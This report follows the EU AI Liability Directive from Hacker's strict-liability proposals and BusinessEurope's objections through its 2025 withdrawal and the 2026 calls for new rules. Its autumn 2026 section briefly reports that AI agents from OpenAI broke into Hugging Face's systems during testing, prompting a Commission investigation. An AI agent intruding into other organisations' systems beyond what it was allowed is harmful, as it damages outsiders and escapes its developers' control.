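Hacker would apply strict liability only to AI systems that would do no harm if they worked perfectly, such as self-driving cars and diagnostic systems. He calls these "illegitimate-harm models". Their developers and professional users would pay for any harm up to a cap, with subsidised insurance for small companies. Credit scoring and recruitment software are "legitimate-harm models", because even perfect versions would turn down borrowers who cannot repay and reject most job applicants. Under strict liability, a bank would owe compensation to people it was right to refuse, which is the problem with immaterial harm in Parliament's draft. For these models, Hacker would instead have courts presume fault and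 causation, and let the company rebut this by disclosing its training data and fairness measurements.

As a rough threshold, he suggests that harm is legitimate if more than about 20% of a system's outputs would cause damage even if its predictions were perfect. (The working paper has "illegitimate" here, evidently by mistake.) He makes exceptions for small companies, which would face only the presumptions for the first three years after launching a product, and for consumers, who would remain liable only for fault. Anyone who developed or used a prohibited AI system would be strictly liable.

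The distinction is useful because it explains why a delivery robot and a credit score need different rules even if both are "high-risk". It is less convincing for medical AI. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 scans, a hospital's doctors would miss 50 tumours, five of them through carelessness, while an AI system would miss 30. With strict liability for AI and fault-based liability for doctors, the hospital pays for 30 mistakes if it uses the system and for five if it doesn't. It therefore saves money by keeping the doctors, although 20 more patients go undiagnosed. A cap and subsidised insurance would reduce this incentive but not remove it. Some medical systems also belong in the other category, such as software that ranks patients for scarce organs, which disadvantages somebody however well it works.

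Ms Smith would probably not benefit from strict liability either, because freezing a real robber's account is harm the bank means to cause. She would still be better off than under the Commission's proposal, since SmartView and the bank would have to prove they had done nothing wrong.

### BusinessEurope: "guilty until proven innocent"

vzbv and AK Europa both stressed that only large companies had opposed strict liability in the Commission's consultation. Google was among the companies that did not support it. BusinessEurope, which represents 40 national industry federations, went further and attacked the easier burden of proof as well.

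BusinessEurope's *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (2023) describes the effect of both proposals as "guilty until proven innocent". BusinessEurope argued that Article 4 would require a company to "prove a negative", namely that its breach had not caused an unexplained decision. The objection has some force, because if nobody can explain why the software produced an output, the company may find it as hard to disprove that the breach caused it as the victim would to prove it.

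But the company is in that position only after a court has found or presumed a breach of duty. If the causal link stays unclear, one side has to lose, and it is reasonable for that to be the party that broke the rules and had more control over the records. "Guilty until proven innocent" better describes the presumption of fault that Parliament wanted for unlisted systems and that the Commission had rejected.

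BusinessEurope had a stronger case when it called the whole problem theoretical. The Commission's impact assessment admitted that no court cases yet showed the difficulties the directive was meant to solve, which the Commission explained by saying that most of the relevant AI systems were not yet on sale. BusinessEurope also cited a 2018 evaluation of the Product Liability Directive, in which about 60% of the claims studied had succeeded. However, those claims dated from 2000 to 2016, and the success rate doesn't account for victims who never made a claim. The evidence is thin on both sides, which supports modest rules or waiting, but not the conclusion that existing law would cope.

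The federation's other main fear was "fishing expeditions", or speculative requests for large amounts of a company's material in the hope of finding something to sue over. A competitor might pose as a victim to obtain trade secrets, or an investor might fund mass claims for profit. BusinessEurope wanted claimants to specify the documents they needed and show a connection to the AI system. It also noted that a third of small and medium-sized companies had no liability insurance and would have to pay for such disputes themselves.

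Article 3's tests of plausibility and proportionality already limited such requests, and vzbv considered these tests too burdensome. Both organisations may have been right, because the same test is easy for a well-funded company and hard for a rejected job applicant. Hacker sensibly proposed applying the full plausibility test to competitors but requiring other claimants to show only that they had suffered damage and that an AI system was involved. This would let in some weak requests from consumers, but judges could still limit what the company had to hand over.

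BusinessEurope complained about the directive but did not ask the Commission to drop it. It supported fault-based liability for AI, partly because it did not want companies to face different national rules for the same system. It objected more strongly to the new Product Liability Directive, which it wanted to limit to physical products and the software inside them.

### Did the new Product Liability Directive make it unnecessary?

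BusinessEurope lost that argument when the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), on 23 October 2024. The directive treats software as a product, including stand-alone software, software supplied as an online service and AI systems (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have meant from the 10th, and the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December".

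The new directive gives victims much of what the AI Liability Directive promised, and in some respects more. A claimant with a plausible case can obtain evidence from the defendant whether or not the AI is high-risk. The court can also require the defendant to present it in an easily understandable form, which would help with the masses of data that worried Hacker. The burden of proof stays with the claimant, but the court presumes a defect if any of these conditions is met:

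- the defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes the causal link. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

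This makes a considerable difference for the pedestrian whose patterned coat confused a delivery robot. She could argue that running into a person in daylight is an obvious malfunction, and the manufacturer would then have to disprove the defect. If the cause was software or a missing safety update within its control, the manufacturer could no longer defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after the sale. It can still rely on the limits of scientific knowledge as a defence, but the relevant period now lasts as long as it controls the product. There is no cap on compensation, unlike in Parliament's 2020 scheme.

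So for injuries caused by defective AI products, the case that the AI Liability Directive had become unnecessary was fairly strong. It was weak for other kinds of claim:

| Claim | Product Liability Directive (2024) | AI Liability Directive, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian sues the robot's manufacturer | Covered, without proof of fault | Covered, with proof of fault |
| She sues the company that runs the robot | Not covered, unless it built or substantially modified the robot | Covered, with proof of fault |
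| A rejected job applicant sues the employer for discrimination | Not covered | Covered if national law compensates the harm and the software made the decision |
| Ms Smith sues SmartView for her financial losses | Not covered | Covered if national law compensates such losses |

The last row contradicts part of Hacker's example. He also applies the proposed product liability rules to Ms Smith's case and concludes that they give her promising ways to win. But penalties and the cost of an eviction are purely financial losses, and he explains later in the paper that those rules cover only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. He therefore considers the rules dysfunctional for many high-risk systems, since employment, credit and insurance software mostly causes financial harm. The final directive has the same basic limits on the harm it covers, although it includes medically recognised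 psychological harm.

The new directive also limits claims to natural persons and excludes damage to property they use exclusively for work. It exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. Claimants can obtain disclosure of evidence only after they sue, unless national law allows it earlier. The AI Liability Directive would have let them see the evidence before deciding whether to go to court.

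The AI Liability Directive would have filled these gaps only in part. As vzbv pointed out, it created no new rights to compensation and only helped people prove claims that national law already recognised. Ms Smith would have gained nothing from it in a country that does not compensate financial harm caused by carelessness. EU equality law already gives victims of discrimination some help by shifting the burden of proof to the defendant once the victims present facts that suggest discrimination. According to Hacker, however, even gathering those facts often overwhelms them. The people who would most clearly lose out without the directive are those injured by a company that carelessly uses somebody else's AI. If the product has no defect, they would have to rely on ordinary national law.

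Kullas and Harta raised a different objection, that the EU might lack the power to adopt the directive. The Commission relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that remove obstacles to trade or significant distortions of competition. Kullas and Harta argued that rules about evidence do not stop anyone from selling an AI system, and that they affect companies' profits but not their production costs. Hacker accepted Article 114 as the legal basis because different national rules make it expensive to sell AI across Europe. That is a good argument for a uniform law but a weaker one for the Commission's directive, which let every member state go further.

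### The study for Parliament, September 2024

While the proposal was before Parliament, the Legal Affairs Committee commissioned a second impact assessment from Hacker. In *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, Hacker found that the Commission had not fully explored the possible policies and had cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. The Commission's main estimate of the benefits supports this criticism because it did not separate the benefits of strict liability from those of easier proof.

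Hacker recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software in general. He discussed a mixed framework of fault-based and strict liability and suggested replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability. According to Stieffatre's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*, Hacker's study, published on 19 September, also urged the Commission to take account of Parliament's 2020 request for strict liability.

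Before Parliament chose Hacker to write the study, he had published a paper calling for strict liability for some systems, a single regulation, and similar rules for AI and other complex software. The study is therefore not independent confirmation of his critique, although this doesn't make its findings about the Commission's analysis less sound. Its recommendation on software also came late, five weeks before the EU adopted the new Product Liability Directive, which set common rules for software manufacturers. A further regulation would have had to focus on what that directive left out, especially the companies that use AI and the financial harm AI can cause. The Legal Affairs Committee, with Voss again as rapporteur, was due to resume its work on the proposal by the end of October.

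## Withdrawal in 2025 and calls for a new law in 2026

Reynders' proposed directive failed before Voss could publish a draft report on it. Many national governments had objected to it by the time Reynders left the Commission at the end of November 2024. In February 2025, the new Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

### What national governments objected to

Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, both had to approve the directive. They had paused work on it until they had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent them an updated text in July 2024. Hungary, which then chaired the Council's meetings, asked the other governments for written comments. The Council's note of 17 October, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), contains 14 replies, but none from Germany or Spain.

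France wanted to stop the talks. It argued that French courts could already order disclosure and presume causation, and that the new Product Liability Directive would spare some victims from having to prove fault. It also recalled that, at a meeting on 17 May 2024, most governments had expressed major reservations about continuing. None of the other 13 explicitly asked to end the negotiations. Sweden came close, since it wanted to delete the presumptions and saw no need for the disclosure rules, which would have left very little of the proposal.

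The rest disagreed about how to change the text. Finland strongly opposed disclosure before a lawsuit, and Lithuania feared that people would abuse it. Denmark wanted to cover only high-risk systems. Belgium asked why victims of lower-risk systems should get less help, and cited Hacker's warning that companies would have staff rubber-stamp AI decisions to escape the directive. Italy could accept the presumption of causality if it did not turn into "veiled forms of strict liability". Latvia suggested considering strict liability, particularly for prohibited AI systems.

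The most damaging objections came from governments that thought the directive would do little for victims. Austria called the relief "only minimal". Czech law already makes some defendants liable without fault, for instance for damage from vehicles or from running a business. The Czech government worried that a fault-based AI law would distract victims from these better options.

The Netherlands supported the directive's aims but thought Article 4 would make proof harder. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. Before a court could presume anything, the victim would have to prove that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. But the software might have recognised the chair and the steering might have been faulty, so the victim would have to rule out a mechanical fault before the presumption could help her prove a fault in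 the software. Dutch claimants could probably still have relied on ordinary Dutch law, because the directive set only minimum rules, but the example shows that the directive required victims to prove too much before the presumption applied.

Hungary tried to save the proposal by redrafting it. On 25 October, the Council of the EU's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024) proposed a much shorter Article 4, without the separate rules for high-risk systems or most of the exceptions. This would have met several Dutch and Belgian complaints, but it moved away from what Denmark wanted, and no redraft could satisfy a government that wanted no directive. MLex's *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* reported that several governments questioned whether the law would add anything at a technical meeting on 11 November, and named France,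 Italy and Denmark.

### Złotowski's case and the split in Parliament

In July 2024 Voss worried that the directive might overlap with the new product liability rules, but he saw enough "loopholes" to continue, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. On 21 January 2025 he set out a timetable for adopting the directive by February 2026.

A week later, the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, which was to advise Voss's Legal Affairs Committee, held a debate that Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* called "rather lively". Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists, was drafting the committee's opinion and wanted to reject the proposal. He argued that another law would harm business and that the EU should first see the full effect of the Product Liability Directive.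 *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* (Werner, 2025) reports that his draft opinion also called the proposal unsupported by evidence.

Waiting to see how the new product liability rules worked made sense for claims against manufacturers, although it would have taken years because the rules would not apply to any product before December 2026. It made less sense for claims outside those rules, since experience with defective robots would not show whether a rejected job applicant needs help proving discrimination.

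Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, called the directive "profoundly unnecessary" and said that many stakeholders wanted it withdrawn because existing law covered every known case. Existing law may have covered these cases in the sense that victims could usually find some legal basis for suing, but the Commission argued that they often could not prove their claims. The Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive.

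Voss replied that the EU had 27 different liability laws and could perhaps combine them. He said Parliament would consider dropping the directive if it added no value for businesses, consumers or member states. His argument for harmonisation suited his own 2020 proposal better than the directive. Under the directive, companies would still have needed experts on each country's rules, as the legal scholar Cristina Frattone points out in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

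### The withdrawal

Voss started a six-week consultation on 3 February, and eight days later the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). Its stated reason was "No foreseeable agreement". IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that the Commission also said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

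Złotowski welcomed the decision, but Voss tried to reverse it. He and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped negotiate the AI Act, wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and two commissioners that year, as Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reported. They proposed including an updated directive in the Commission's next digital simplification package. In May, the consumer protection committee adopted Złotowski's position that the directive was premature and unnecessary, and asked Voss's committee to reject it.

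The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). Parliament could still challenge the decision before the European Court of Justice, though Frattone expected the Court to uphold it if the Commission gave adequate reasons. On 3 December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to sue, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

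### Why the Commission gave up

The governments' comments partly support the Commission's explanation. Agreement was unlikely soon, and even in May 2024 most governments had doubted that the talks should continue. But the Council had held only preliminary discussions, according to the European Parliament's timeline, and Poland, which began chairing the Council in January 2025, was interested in continuing. Parliament had no position either, and Voss's draft was due on 4 June.

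Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner for relations with Parliament and governments, said that the proposals on the list were stuck, "at times for many years" (LexisNexis). That description fits some of the other proposals better than the one on AI liability, on which talks had resumed only the previous summer after a deliberate pause. The list contained about 30 proposals, the oldest from 2008.

The Commission's drive to simplify EU law explains the timing better than deadlock does. If disagreement had been the only problem, the Commission could have waited four months to see whether Voss's draft changed anything. Instead, it dropped the directive as part of a programme to reduce regulation.

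Companies also wanted the directive withdrawn. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU called for this in a January position paper, according to Mondaq's *Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. Hahn's remark about stakeholders suggests that such requests reached MEPs, but neither fact shows that lobbying decided the outcome.

The evidence for pressure from the US government is mostly timing. The Commission announced the withdrawal immediately after Vice-President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) connects the two events. Vance's speech can't have caused objections that governments had made months earlier. It may have made the Commission keener to drop an AI law publicly, but Frattone is right that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Most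 likely, resistance in the Council made the directive easy to give up, and the simplification drive gave the Commission a reason to do so then.

### Strict liability returns

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, later argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). But withdrawing it left the existing differences between national laws in place.

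While the directive was under negotiation, supporters of strict liability had some reason to accept it, because it would have helped victims a little and required a later review of strict liability. After the withdrawal, they no longer had these benefits to lose and could ask for strict liability directly.

On 7 April 2025, consumer and civil society groups urged the Commission to begin work immediately on new rules that would "at the very least" include liability without fault, in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025). BEUC's *Joint letter* (2025) lists the signatories as BEUC, ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office, Enforce and Mozilla. The groups also used the Commission's language of simplification, arguing that one regime would replace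 27 and that liability rules impose no obligations before a product goes on sale.

The last point leaves out insurance, which a careful company may have to buy before it harms anyone. The letter's examples are a bigger problem. In one, a consumer can't realistically prove that an insurer's AI system caused the discrimination she suffered. She would still have to prove this under strict liability. Access to the insurer's records might help her more than a no-fault rule, and the withdrawn directive would have provided it for high-risk systems.

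Parliament published a more detailed case for strict liability on 24 July, eight days after the Commission had approved the withdrawal. The Legal Affairs Committee had requested the study from the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2025) recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a "single responsible operator" to avoid several companies blaming one another. According to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025), he considered Reynders' original directive worse than no legislation at all.

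The provider or the deployer (the AI Act's term for a professional user) would be responsible, depending on how closely each was involved. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the study allows both to be held liable. Bertolini chose these parties because they are professionals who serve many users. A company that runs 500 delivery robots, for example, may see the same failure ten times, whereas each injured pedestrian sees it once. The company can investigate, demand a repair from the manufacturer, and combine the ten losses into one product liability claim. It pays the victims first and then recovers what it can from whoever was at fault.

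This resembles Parliament's scheme of 2020, but it is stricter in several respects:

| | Parliament's resolution, 2020 | Bertolini's study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems under strict liability | Those on a separate list, which Parliament left empty | High-risk systems as defined by the AI Act |
| Main defence | Force majeure | Force majeure, and possibly reckless behaviour by the victim |
| Harm covered | Death, injury, property damage and significant immaterial harm | Any physical or virtual harm, including damage to the AI system itself |
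| Maximum payment | €2 million or €1 million, depending on the harm | None |

The main objection is that the operator may have little control over what goes wrong. Frattone had already written that Parliament's 2020 scheme could be disproportionate in making every frontend user strictly liable, including people without expertise. Bertolini's version avoids part of this problem because a deployer is by definition a professional, which would exclude the owner of a robot lawnmower. But a small firm that buys recruitment software would have to pay, without a cap, for harm it could not foresee or prevent. It would then have to try to recover the money from a supplier that might be much larger or insolvent.

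Bertolini's scheme solves the problem of the empty list by using the AI Act's categories, but these were written for a different purpose. They include recruitment and credit scoring, which Hacker had wanted to exempt from strict liability, and they may leave out the delivery drones that first made strict liability attractive to Parliament.

### The debate of autumn 2026

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) from OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face in summer 2026, and that by October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. MEPs called for the directive's revival in written question E-10-2026-003743. The Commission seems not to have published a written answer by early December, but its members had made its position clear in public.

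At a summit in Dublin in mid-October, Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). On 2 August, the Commission had gained the power to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose AI models.

Benifei answered that the Act lets authorities fine a company but does not compensate the people it has harmed. He is right, and this is the main weakness in Virkkunen's argument. The Act can still help victims indirectly, because a national court may treat a breach of the Act as evidence of carelessness. But victims would have to discover the breach and prove that it led to their loss, and the withdrawn directive was meant to make both easier.

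Members of Parliament argued about liability during a debate on the global governance of AI on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that AI companies should be liable like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on a package that weakened and delayed parts of the AI Act, replied that the Act already provided a full set of rules. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet while European developers fell behind their American and Chinese competitors.

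Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the new Product Liability Directive already contained nearly the rule she described. Her more specific demand for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI concerned a real gap. Kokalari did not address that gap, or compensation in general, in her reply. The delay she had helped negotiate may make claims harder for a while, since a victim can't cite the breach of a duty that doesn't yet apply.

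Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, defended the withdrawal. According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), he said that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", and that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive covered certain aspects of liability. His account of the Council agrees with the documents from 2024 and explains why the old proposal failed, but it is not an argument against a different one. Strict liability would avoid the complicated presumptions that so many governments disliked, though Italy had objected even to a disguised form of strict liability.

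Bringing back the AI Liability Directive would also do little for a company in Hugging Face's position. Companies can't sue under the Product Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have let them sue, but they would have had to prove fault, and a court could have ordered disclosure only if the agent counted as a high-risk system. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems, so Bertolini's scheme might not cover such an incident either.

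In the October 2026 debate, Voss still called for liability rules, but as part of a larger system of control that would also include international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market, and incident notification. He had also criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act, saying that companies were not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models. His position was closer to Benifei's than to Kokalari's, although he and Kokalari belong to the same political group.

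The agent incidents also weaken the Commission's reason for postponing strict liability in 2022, which was that the relevant products were not yet widely on sale. That reason may still hold for the machines the Commission had in mind, since the incidents do not show that delivery robots or driverless cars had become common on European streets. But the companies under investigation were reportedly still testing their agents when the agents got into other organisations' systems. An AI system can therefore harm outsiders before anyone sells it, so the number of products on the market is a poor guide to when the law should act. The directive's planned review is also gone, so the Commission no longer has a deadline for reconsidering the question.

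In November the discussion widened to chatbots. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) reported on a seminar that the liberal group held in Parliament on the 10th. The group recalled the Commission's promise to assess whether a new liability proposal was warranted, and said one question for that assessment was how easily families could get redress when a child suffers harm. This position was more open than the one its member Hahn had taken in January 2025, but the group did not demand strict liability. For chatbots placed on the market from 9 December, families will be able to use the new Product Liability Directive if they can show a defect or a court presumes one.
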